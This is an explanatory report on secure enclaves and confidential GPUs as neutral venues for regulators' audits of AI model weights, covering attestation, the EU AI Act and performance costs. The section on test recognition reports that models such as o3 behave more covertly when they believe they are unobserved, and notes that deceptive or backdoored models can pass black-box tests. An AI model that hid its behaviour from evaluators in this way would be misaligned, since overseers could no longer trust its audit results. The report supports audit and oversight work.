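# Secure enclaves as neutral venues for regulators' audits of AI model weights

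## What an enclave audit is and how an enclave works

An enclave audit tests an AI model inside a protected part of a computer, so that the company that owns the model doesn't have to reveal its weights to the tester and the tester doesn't have to reveal the test to the company. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware could run the model. Engineers call the protected part a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware isolates it, so whoever operates the machine should be unable to read or change what runs there.

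Four parties take part in an enclave audit. The developer owns the weights. The auditor, which may be a regulator, a government institute or a contractor, supplies the test. The host, often a cloud company, holds and operates the physical machine. The chip maker designs the processor and certifies the keys that the processor uses to sign statements about itself. One company may fill more than one role.

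### What each side fears

The developer fears that its model's weights will be stolen. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say that the leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and that governments increasingly treat the security of weights as a national security matter. Auditors also tend to ask for a version without safety training because it shows the most a model can do, and the developer would presumably least want that version stolen.

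The auditor fears that its questions will reach the developer and end up in the training data. A good score may then show only that the model has seen the test. Today an outside tester usually sends questions to the developer's servers through an API, the interface that customers' programs use, so the developer can read them. Some developers promise to delete the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify that promise.

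ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, requires zero-retention agreements from the companies whose models it tests. It still calls the question set it sends them "semi-private" because it accepts that some questions may leak over time. Partly for this reason, it releases a new version of the test roughly every year. In June 2026, it declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the prompts for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The following month, however, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave semi-private scores for another Anthropic model.

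A leak can happen without bad faith, but a developer could also cheat deliberately. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen case, in which a car's software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer could use a simpler method, because it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the system throughout. Some tests are also dangerous in themselves, since questions about cyberattacks, for example, can contain material that a government would not want to circulate.

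### How much a leak would matter

Evidence that public tests get into training data is now strong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company probed, including models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem text for some of the benchmark's 500 programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

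*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) went further by letting four public base models keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other items from the same test, reproducing 96% of the coding test HumanEval, including solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. With every leaked item marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models.

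A model might have solved a question without having seen it before, so evidence that it recalls the question does not show how much its score is inflated. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this inflation with 2,048 new tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that the task did not contain. Paired versions of the same model each learned the facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure to the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and a gain remained when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks.

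Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found the opposite about rewording in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026). They trained small models, of at most 344 million parameters, on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved and about a hundred raised it sharply, but the whole gain vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The two results probably do not conflict, because Schaeffer's models had memorised wording, whereas Singh's had learned a fact that the reworded task still required. An auditor whose questions have leaked should therefore not rely on rewording to make them a fair test again.

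None of this work documented questions leaking through an audit. Both experiments also repeated the leaked material many times (Singh used each record 32 times), so a single copy in a server log might have much less effect. The auditor's fear is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because the auditor cannot see what happens to the questions after they arrive.

### How an enclave works

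On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual computers and can read and write the memory of all of them. Encrypting the disk and the network does not protect that memory, because a processor has to compute on decrypted data, which an ordinary server holds in memory during the computation. An administrator with enough privilege could copy a model's weights out of memory during a test.

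*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's design protects a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. When a protected virtual machine starts, a small separate processor on the same chip generates a random key unique to it. Encryption engines in the memory controller use the key to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and where in physical memory its data goes, but it never holds the key and can read the data only as ciphertext.

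Encryption alone does not stop a hostile hypervisor from tampering with memory. The hypervisor cannot read an encrypted block, but it can still swap the block for another or restore an older copy, and so disrupt the computation. AMD's hardware therefore keeps a table of which block belongs to which virtual machine, checks it on the relevant memory accesses, and raises a fault if a block has moved.

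A developer in another city cannot see any of this, and relies on measurement and attestation to tell a real enclave from an ordinary server set up to look like one. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the enclave's software, which the chip computes as the software loads. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software differs. An attestation is a report of that measurement, signed by the chip with a private key derived from secrets that the chip maker burned into the silicon at the factory. The chip maker publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The recipient then compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement that the agreed software should produce. In practice, this comparison takes several checks. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues,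 2026), the report can also carry a fresh public key that the enclave made when it started. Only the enclave that the report describes can decrypt data encrypted to that key.

An attestation's signature identifies the software that the chip loaded. It is no evidence that the software is any good, so someone also has to read the code. If the image contains a backdoor, as Asad and colleagues note, the chip will still sign the measurement of the backdoored image. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a program that sends all its data to another server destroys confidentiality even if the memory encryption works perfectly.

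### One program or a whole virtual computer

Intel's SGX creates an enclave around a single program. Early enclaves of this kind had little memory, and developers had to write software specially for them. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP create an enclave around an entire virtual computer, including its operating system. Ordinary software runs in this kind of enclave, called a confidential virtual machine, much as it would elsewhere. Confidential virtual machines are better suited to auditing a large model, especially because they can work with a confidential GPU, an AI chip with its own protections.

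Confidential virtual machines are convenient, but they require trust in more software. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for an enclave's guarantees to hold. In a confidential virtual machine, it includes the processor, its microcode, the security processor's firmware, the virtual machine's own firmware, the operating system kernel, the software that starts and contains programs, and the audit program. A flaw in any of these can undo the protection. SGX has a smaller trusted computing base because it keeps the operating system outside the enclave.

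Outsiders cannot inspect the code in the lowest layers because chip makers keep it closed. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that this code is identical for every customer, since a host then cannot give one of them a doctored version. The trusted computing base excludes the hypervisor, the host's administrators and the host's other customers. The host can still stop an audit at any time by cutting the power, and no enclave design tries to prevent this.

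Trask and colleagues say that a host and a chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protection. This seems somewhat generous, since a host with the right equipment might manage without the chip maker's help. Asad and colleagues write that AMD's design does not defend against physical attacks on a running machine or against side channels, such as the timing of operations.

### Two millionaires and one audit

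So far the enclave protects one customer from the host. An audit has two customers who distrust each other, and Trask and colleagues explain this case with an old puzzle from cryptography. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal a bank balance. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and check the attestation to make sure that the enclave is running that program and no other. They send in their numbers only after these checks. Neither has to trust the other, because the enclave can only do what both agreed to in advance with the numbers.

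Put weights and test questions in place of the bank balances and the result is a double-blind evaluation. A simple one might go like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the model, the software, the result that may come out and who will receive it.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a rented machine. This brings no privilege except the ability to switch it off.
3. Each side asks for an attestation and compares it with the reference value.
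4. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor sends in the questions and the code that scores the answers. If the two sets of code have to fit closely together, each side can first share a dummy version for the other to practise on.
5. Both sides approve the code, and the enclave puts the questions to the model.
6. The agreed result, perhaps no more than a table of scores, goes to the agreed recipients. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

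Google DeepMind and several partners have used this kind of procedure on a commercial Gemini model. Approving the code is the awkward step. The millionaires could read every line of their program, but a developer's code for running its model is itself a trade secret, and sometimes so is an auditor's code for scoring it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea behind enclave audits predates their use on AI models. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues used the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce a prior agreement about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

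They saw three obstacles to such arrangements. The copy problem is that anyone who receives a copy of some information can do what they like with it. The bundling problem is the difficulty of proving one fact without revealing others, as when someone shows a driver's licence to prove their age and reveals everything else on the card. The recursive oversight problem is that an overseer who sees everything must also be overseen. An auditor that took away a copy of the weights would face all three.

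The 2020 paper also breaks structured transparency into five components, which the millionaires illustrate well enough:

- Input privacy means that neither sees the other's balance.
- Output privacy means that neither can work the balance out from the answer. A millionaire who could rerun the program with different numbers would soon close in on it.
- Input verification means that the balances are true. The program will happily compare two lies.
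- Output verification means that the program really did compare the numbers.
- Flow governance means that neither can change the program alone.

That paper mentions secure enclaves only in a list of tools for input privacy. With attestation, they also provide much of what output verification requires. They do not help establish that a developer has loaded the model it sells, or that the scores reveal nothing about the questions.

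By 2025 there were several proposals for private audits of AI models, but Bucknall and colleagues objected that nearly all of them protected only the developer. A 2023 design for a flexible query interface had the developer read and approve all of the auditor's code. Schemes that used zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement cryptographically without revealing the data behind it, assumed that the developer could watch the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues defined the problem of protecting both sides using four sets. P<sub>D</sub> is what the developer wants to hide from the auditor, and R<sub>A</sub> is what the auditor needs from the developer. P<sub>A</sub> is what the auditor wants to hide from the developer, and R<sub>D</sub> is what the developer needs from the auditor. There is a mutual privacy problem when P<sub>D</sub> ∩ R<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>A</sub> ∩ R<sub>D</sub> are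 both non-empty, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

The developer has no legitimate need for the test questions themselves, but it does need assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed limits. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the audit, which exposes the questions and so puts them in P<sub>A</sub> ∩ R<sub>D</sub>. With an enclave, the developer can instead approve in advance what the auditor's code is able to do. Bucknall and colleagues also consider a neutral organisation that would see both sides' secrets. This would need no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the organisation.

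Bucknall and colleagues respond to two objections to letting auditors keep their methods secret. The first is that the public should be able to scrutinise the tests. They reply that an accreditation body could vouch for auditors and that less sensitive tests could stay open. The second is that developers know their own models best and can help. Anthropic made this point after an early audit by the group now called METR, saying it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give auditors deeper access and more information about the model, and accept that auditors will sometimes spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

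## Deciding what access the audit needs and whether to use an enclave

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim the audit tests. If a developer says that its public chatbot refuses requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor can test that by sending such requests and reading the replies. If the developer says instead that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, refusals don't prove it, and the auditor needs a version without safety training. If the developer says that the model does not hide its knowledge during tests, the auditor may have to examine the model's internal computations, because its replies might be misleading.

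Auditors can decide what access to request by asking how the claim they are checking could be false even if the planned test found no problem, and what access would reveal that. This matters mostly when a test finds nothing. A model that writes a working cyberattack in a test can write cyberattacks, however little access the tester had, but how much a clean result shows depends on how thorough the search was.

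### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Each combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

- **AL1, black-box access.** The auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. This level also includes versions without safety training, a switch for the safety filters, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An auditor could put virology questions to an unrestricted version and read its reasoning to tell a refusal from ignorance.
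- **AL2, grey-box access.** The auditor can also train the model further on its own data and see the probability the model gives each word. An auditor could train the model on a few hacking problems to see whether an ability that safety training had suppressed comes back.
- **AL3, white-box access.** The auditor can read and change activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and train it towards an objective of the auditor's choosing. An auditor could look in the activations for signs that the model is representing a lie as a lie.

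White-box access does not require a copy of the weights, because a developer can offer these operations through an API or on its own premises. But Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They also argue that information cannot fully make up for shallow access. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an auditor who has the whole training dataset.

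The labels are less precise than they look. Charnock and colleagues count viewing activations as a grey-box method but leave it out of AL2. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three labels but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in AL2. Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. An audit agreement should therefore list the operations the auditor may perform rather than rely on the name of a level.

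### When the model recognises the test

The strongest recent argument for white-box access is that a model that can detect when it is being tested could pass every black-box evaluation and then behave differently in use. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, makes this argument in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026).

Apollo and OpenAI tested this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

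A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning, so auditors who read the reasoning may miss this. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5% and stated awareness at 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to this awareness in two models, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

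Apollo concludes that evaluators need, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo also wants them to have access to activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. If a developer's own staff can suppress the model's awareness of testing, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool.

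Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, and the o3 experiment required editing text, which is well short of full white-box access. The argument still seems right for claims about a model's honesty or motives, because an honest model and a carefully deceptive one would both produce a clean black-box result. It is weaker for tests of whether filters block a list of known attacks. Apollo leaves the infrastructure for others to work out, but expects that sensitive tests could take place in "protected and isolated evaluation environments", and an enclave would fit that description.

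### What European law provides

A regulator also needs the right to demand access. In the European Union, *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the provider (the Act's word for the developer) is complying with the Act, if the documents it has supplied are insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

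That wording does not mention weights. The Commission addressed them in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Access may now include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may extend to everything the provider's employees can reach. The provider must not leave in place technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

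To address the auditor's fear of leaks, the same regulation lets the Commission require the provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Under *Article 101*, a provider that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

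A request for access must state its purpose and reasons, and the access must suit the evaluation's objectives, so a provider might be able to challenge a demand for weights if API access would answer the same question. The regulation does not mention enclaves, but it requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access, and nothing in it seems to prevent the Commission from specifying an enclave. Before making a formal request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which would be a good time to propose one.

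A separate text, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the evaluations that developers arrange themselves. It is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed it. Signatories promise evaluators "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output), chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission.

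Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their access levels, so that AL1 is best practice, AL2 the state of the art and AL3 more innovative. This is a useful description of current practice, but the definition offers the standards as different routes to what is suitable and necessary, and does not say that a developer may choose the lowest. Charnock and colleagues accept that best practice may not be enough to comply. The Code also requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities and to minimise the risk that the model deceives them. These requirements are hard to reconcile with black-box access if Apollo is right.

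The Code's signatories commit to protecting unreleased weights during use by "implementing confidential computing as appropriate", with attested hardware enclaves. A developer that already uses enclaves for security would have less to build for an audit.

### What deeper access puts at risk

The RUSI report is the most detailed attempt so far to match kinds of access to security risks. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and rated each combination of access and risk as high, medium or low. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, though they call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project. The report does not cover access by government regulators, so a regulator has to adapt the results.

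Even ordinary queries carry a medium risk of model theft, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation. Permission to read the model's internals raises that risk to high. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous, because an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards, and every later user would receive the altered model.

An enclave would change this ranking. If the auditor works on a copy that disappears when the enclave shuts down, the auditor's changes cannot reach the public. Theft remains a danger because results that leave the enclave could carry information about the weights. The report recommends enclaves as a control against theft and accidental exposure, and makes the developer responsible for providing them.

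To guard against theft, it also recommends that the two sides log and review the evaluator's sessions, and it makes the developer responsible for reviewing patterns of queries. These are sensible precautions against a dishonest evaluator, but they show the developer what the evaluator is asking, which the Code's promise on storage and the Commission's power over logging are meant to prevent. In an enclave, approving the auditor's code in advance can replace this monitoring.

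### The alternatives to an enclave

**An API with a no-logging promise** is the cheapest arrangement because it uses servers that the developer already runs. It can support claims about the model's behaviour and, if the developer builds the necessary functions, some white-box tests. The auditor's questions pass through the developer's machines, and the auditor cannot verify that the developer doesn't keep them, although the Code and the Commission's new powers give the promise more weight than a private contract would. That risk may be acceptable for a test that the auditor will publish or retire soon afterwards.

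**Transferring the weights** to the auditor exposes the developer's model instead of the auditor's questions. If the auditor also receives the software needed to run the model, it can test almost any claim about the model without showing the developer its questions. It must pay for hardware that can run the model and for security that can protect the weights. Hurel and colleagues note that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and that the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A regulator would presumably guard a single copy far better than a large group of researchers did. Still, nobody can take back weights once they are public, and a developer has little reason to accept that risk if another method would answer the question.

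**Embedded assessors** work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. The July regulation seems to allow the Commission's own evaluators to work this way. Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards that other industries routinely use for on-site work, such as document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening.

Embedding mainly requires time from skilled people on both sides. It lets assessors examine things that no test of a finished model would show, such as how the company trains its models, what its own tests found and whether staff follow the safety rules. Embedding is a poor way to keep a test secret, because the assessors use the company's systems. It may also complicate the assessors' later work for the regulator. When the Commission appoints an independent expert, it must take into account the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12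 months. A recent payment or contract from a developer does not automatically bar a group, but the Commission would have to consider it.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** rely on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which is like a sealed fingerprint of the weights, then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights gave a particular answer. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. This works very well for narrow claims, such as that the same model produced every answer in a test. However, the developer normally runs the computation and so sees the questions, and the proof doesn't show whether the answer reflects the model's full capabilities.

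The amount of computation is the larger obstacle. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each step performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for every word or part of a word it writes, and the proof has to cover all of them. Other cryptographic methods, such as computing directly on encrypted data, could also hide the questions but would add a lot of computation too. Charnock and colleagues expect that privacy-preserving tools, including enclaves, must become more efficient on large computations before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Enclaves need less computation than the cryptographic methods because the chip performs the ordinary computation without having to prove each step.

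**An enclave** is the only one of these options that currently offers a practical way to hide both a large model's weights and the auditor's questions. It adds the cost of suitable chips to the work of agreeing on the code and checking it. Charnock and colleagues note that enclave methods have also required all parties to be online at the same time. An enclave is best for tests that the auditor can write down in advance. In white-box work, the auditor often chooses each experiment based on the last result, and every result that leaves the enclave is another chance for information about the weights to escape. A "glass-box" design is meant to allow such work within limits.

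### Whether secrecy is the main obstacle

A sceptic might say that enclaves solve a minor problem, because outside audits mostly fail for ordinary reasons. Developers decide whom to admit, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that they could favour research that matched their priorities or threatened them less commercially. Auditors also often get too little time. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, although the Code regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. And a willing company could grant deep access without an enclave, through an API or on its own premises.

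Much of this is correct. An enclave cannot make a developer take part, and setting up a regulator's first one will probably take more time than a one-week test allows. The Code also lets a developer go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or if an early search finds nobody qualified, and encryption will not close those gaps.

It is hard to tell whether a developer is protecting secrets or is simply unwilling to be audited. Hurel and colleagues report that developers restrict access out of concern for security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Some developers may be using security as an excuse, and a project that Google supported is not the best evidence of whether they are. An enclave helps in either case, because it addresses a sincere concern and leaves an insincere developer needing another reason to refuse. Bucknall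 and colleagues also criticised the neglect of evaluators' secrets, which a more willing developer would not fix by itself.

The objection about legal powers has also weakened in Europe since August 2026, because the Commission can now demand deep access. Handling the weights and questions safely is therefore more pressing than it was when developers could decline. A regulator should first settle its legal right to the access and the length of the test, then consider an enclave if a leak of the weights and a leak of the questions would both do serious harm. If only one would, a simpler method will often be enough.

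| Method | What the auditor learns | What the developer learns | Cost for a large model | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with a no-logging promise | Answers, and any internal data the API offers | The questions, if it breaks the promise | Low, unless the developer must build new functions | The claim concerns behaviour and a leak of the questions would do little harm |
| Transfer of the weights | The weights and everything it can find out from them | Only what the auditor reports | High: hardware and strong security at the auditor's site | The test needs free exploration and the auditor can protect the weights |
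| Embedded assessors | Internal records, systems and practices, within an agreed scope | Probably most of the tests | Mainly skilled staff time | The claim concerns how the company trains, tests or protects its models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Answers, and proof of which committed model gave them | The questions, in the usual design | Too high for a broad audit at present | The claim is narrow and the questions need not be secret |
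| Enclave | The agreed results | The agreed results and the limits on the auditor's code | Moderate: special hardware, set-up and code review | Weights and questions are both secret and the auditor can specify the test in advance |

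## Choosing the processors and estimating the cost

An enclave for a large model has to cover two kinds of chip. The confidential virtual machine runs on an Intel or AMD processor, but most of the model's computation runs on GPUs, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs (H100 and H200) and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell (B200 and B300).

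Some developers don't run their models only on NVIDIA chips. Anthropic, for example, also uses Amazon's chips and Google's TPUs. TPUs do not yet support confidential computing, as elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A white paper by Anthropic lists two ways to bring an AI chip into an enclave: build the protection into the chip, or bridge the processor's enclave to it. The second presumably requires more trust. For an audit in the near future, a developer may have to adapt its model to NVIDIA hardware. Trask and colleagues tested their Gemini model on an NVIDIA H100.

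### Joining the processor to the GPU

The GPU sits outside the confidential virtual machine, at the far end of a connection that the host could tap. NVIDIA has published only outlines of how it protects that connection. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the details on an H100. The setup goes roughly like this:

1. The GPU starts with firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and checks each stage before running it.
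2. NVIDIA's driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, and a small processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic and for each direction.
3. A firewall on the GPU shuts the host out of the protected memory and most of the control registers.
4. Software in the confidential virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation, checks it against NVIDIA's reference values, and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
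5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The developer and the auditor need evidence about both the processor and the GPU, so they have to trust two chip makers. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service can verify the two chips' reports together.

Once the GPU is ready, data crosses the connection encrypted. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. Results return the same way. Each channel also counts its messages, so an old message replayed by the host will fail the integrity check.

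### What the GPU leaves unencrypted

The GPU does not encrypt its own memory, so the weights and questions are stored there in plain form, behind the firewall (Yin and Wang, 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*). Marketing can be misleading on this point. Phala, which sells confidential cloud computing, advertises AES-256 encryption for all GPU memory, even though Yin and Wang both list Phala email addresses on their paper. On the H100, the memory is in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to read the memory directly. NVIDIA does not claim that its design stops this attack.

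When a model needs several GPUs, they exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink and through switches. Hopper doesn't encrypt this traffic. Its multi-GPU mode instead gives one customer a whole group of GPUs, so no other customer shares the links. Blackwell encrypts the links and no longer requires the switches to be trusted. A host can therefore divide an eight-GPU machine among several customers running confidential workloads, in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

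An audit would probably rent the whole machine, so sharing matters little. The larger concern is that the host might tap the links, and a developer worried about this should prefer Blackwell. However, Yin and Wang found that even Blackwell's attestation does not cover the software that manages the switches or the routes programmed into them. Encryption should limit what a badly configured switch could reveal, but the customer cannot verify the configuration.

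### What outsiders could inspect

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University have done the most detailed independent study of the design. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the data passing between the virtual machine and the GPU, and identified six routes that the data takes.

Most of the commands and data that Gu and colleagues could check were encrypted. The commands that erase GPU memory, and those that set up certain secure channels, were signed but not encrypted, so a host could read them but not alter them undetected. A host could also see when the driver sent certain commands and could alter the pointers that mark the next one, which might repeat, skip or reorder commands. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal something about a transfer's size. The signals that report when the GPU has finished erasing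 memory were also unprotected. Gu and colleagues reported these findings to NVIDIA. They did not extract any weights.

The researchers could not assess the route that matters most to an audit, which runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. CUDA carries the weights and the user's data, but its central parts are closed. The researchers could see CUDA fetch encryption keys, but their account of what it does with them is partly an informed guess. They could not read the GPU's firmware either. With the firewall up, 1,042 register fields still returned values to the host, and NVIDIA has not published what those fields do.

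The experiments used one H100 at a time because the test machine did not yet support confidential mode across several GPUs. They therefore did not cover the encrypted links between GPUs that a large audit would rely on. The GPU's protection also depends on the processor's, since anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine can reach the GPU from there.

### Will the model fit?

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has about 744 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights need about 744 GB. It uses only about 40 billion parameters for any one word, but all of them have to be in memory. Eight H200s hold 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB, which leaves about 384 GB for everything else.

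Most of the remaining memory goes to the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far. Vultr, a cloud company, reports 89.43 GiB for the model and 64.49 GiB for the cache in a guide to running GLM-5 on eight B200s. These look like figures for each GPU, so the model would take about 715 GiB (768 GB) in total, about 3% above the simple estimate. The cache had room for 691,392 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for about 270 test questions at once if each question and answer together take 2,560 tokens.

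At two bytes per parameter, the same model needs 1,488 GB. That is too much for eight H200s, and it leaves no useful room on eight B200s, which have about 183 GB each. Eight B300s would hold it easily, since Yin and Wang saw 267 GiB on each, or roughly 2,290 GB in all. Storing each parameter in half a byte would let much larger models fit, but compression can change a model's answers slightly, so the audited version should use the same precision as the one the developer sells.

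### Models that need several machines

NVIDIA's confidential mode covers up to eight GPUs in one machine, but companies often run a model on more. For example, DaoCloud's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a non-confidential service that runs GLM-5.2 on three servers with eight B300s each. DaoCloud used a compressed version of the model and was trying to answer customers quickly. An audit can usually run more slowly, so a model that its developer serves from three machines may well fit on one.

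The largest models may not fit on one machine. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, and they call clusters of confidential machines their next milestone. Linking these machines is difficult because confidential mode prevents a GPU from sending data directly to a network card, as it usually would. The data has to go through both machines' CPUs instead, with encryption at each step.

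One workaround is to put the first half of the model's layers on one machine and the second half on another, so that relatively little data crosses the network. That might be fast enough for an audit, but neither of the main Blackwell studies measured it. A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and network card read the virtual machine's private memory directly. Linux gained initial support for parts of this approach in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's drivers for Hopper and Blackwell still relied on bounce buffers.

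### How much speed the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the most careful measurements on Blackwell in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, with the same disks and GPUs, changing only the confidential-computing settings and restarting the machine between runs. An earlier run without these controls had shown a 16% performance loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%.

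The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters. On eight B200s, confidential mode reduced the number of tokens per second by 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another. The reduction was smaller on four B200s, at 1.5%, because fewer GPUs had to exchange encrypted data. These tests used software adapted to confidential mode. On a single GPU, an unadapted server running a small model generated 34 to 39% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode.

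Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed, so the loss has to come from communication, and Asad and Grunseid traced it to three causes:

- **Instructions.** The processor tells the GPU what to do, one operation at a time. Each instruction took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A real model running on the serving program vLLM lost 2.28 milliseconds per step, about what 185 such instructions would add.
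- **Waiting.** The server normally prepares the next step while it collects the last token from the GPU. In confidential mode it has to stop until the token arrives, unless a separate worker collects it.
- **Links between GPUs.** Encryption reduced their capacity by 10 to 18%.

Software can largely remove the first two. An optimisation called CUDA graphs records a sequence of operations once and replays it with a single instruction. In a test program with 181 operations per step, confidential mode made the program 2.41 times slower when the processor sent the operations one by one, but only 1.04 times slower when it replayed a recording. The encrypted links are harder to avoid. They cause the most slowdown while the model processes a question, so with eight GPUs the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A multiple-choice test has one-letter answers, so its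 loss would probably be near the high end.

Published figures vary widely, mostly because of the software. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured vLLM without the adaptations and found much larger losses:

| Measured by | Model and GPUs | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s | SGLang, adapted | About 3% |
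| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B on B300s | SGLang, adapted | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | Several smaller models on B300s | vLLM, not adapted | 13–27% |
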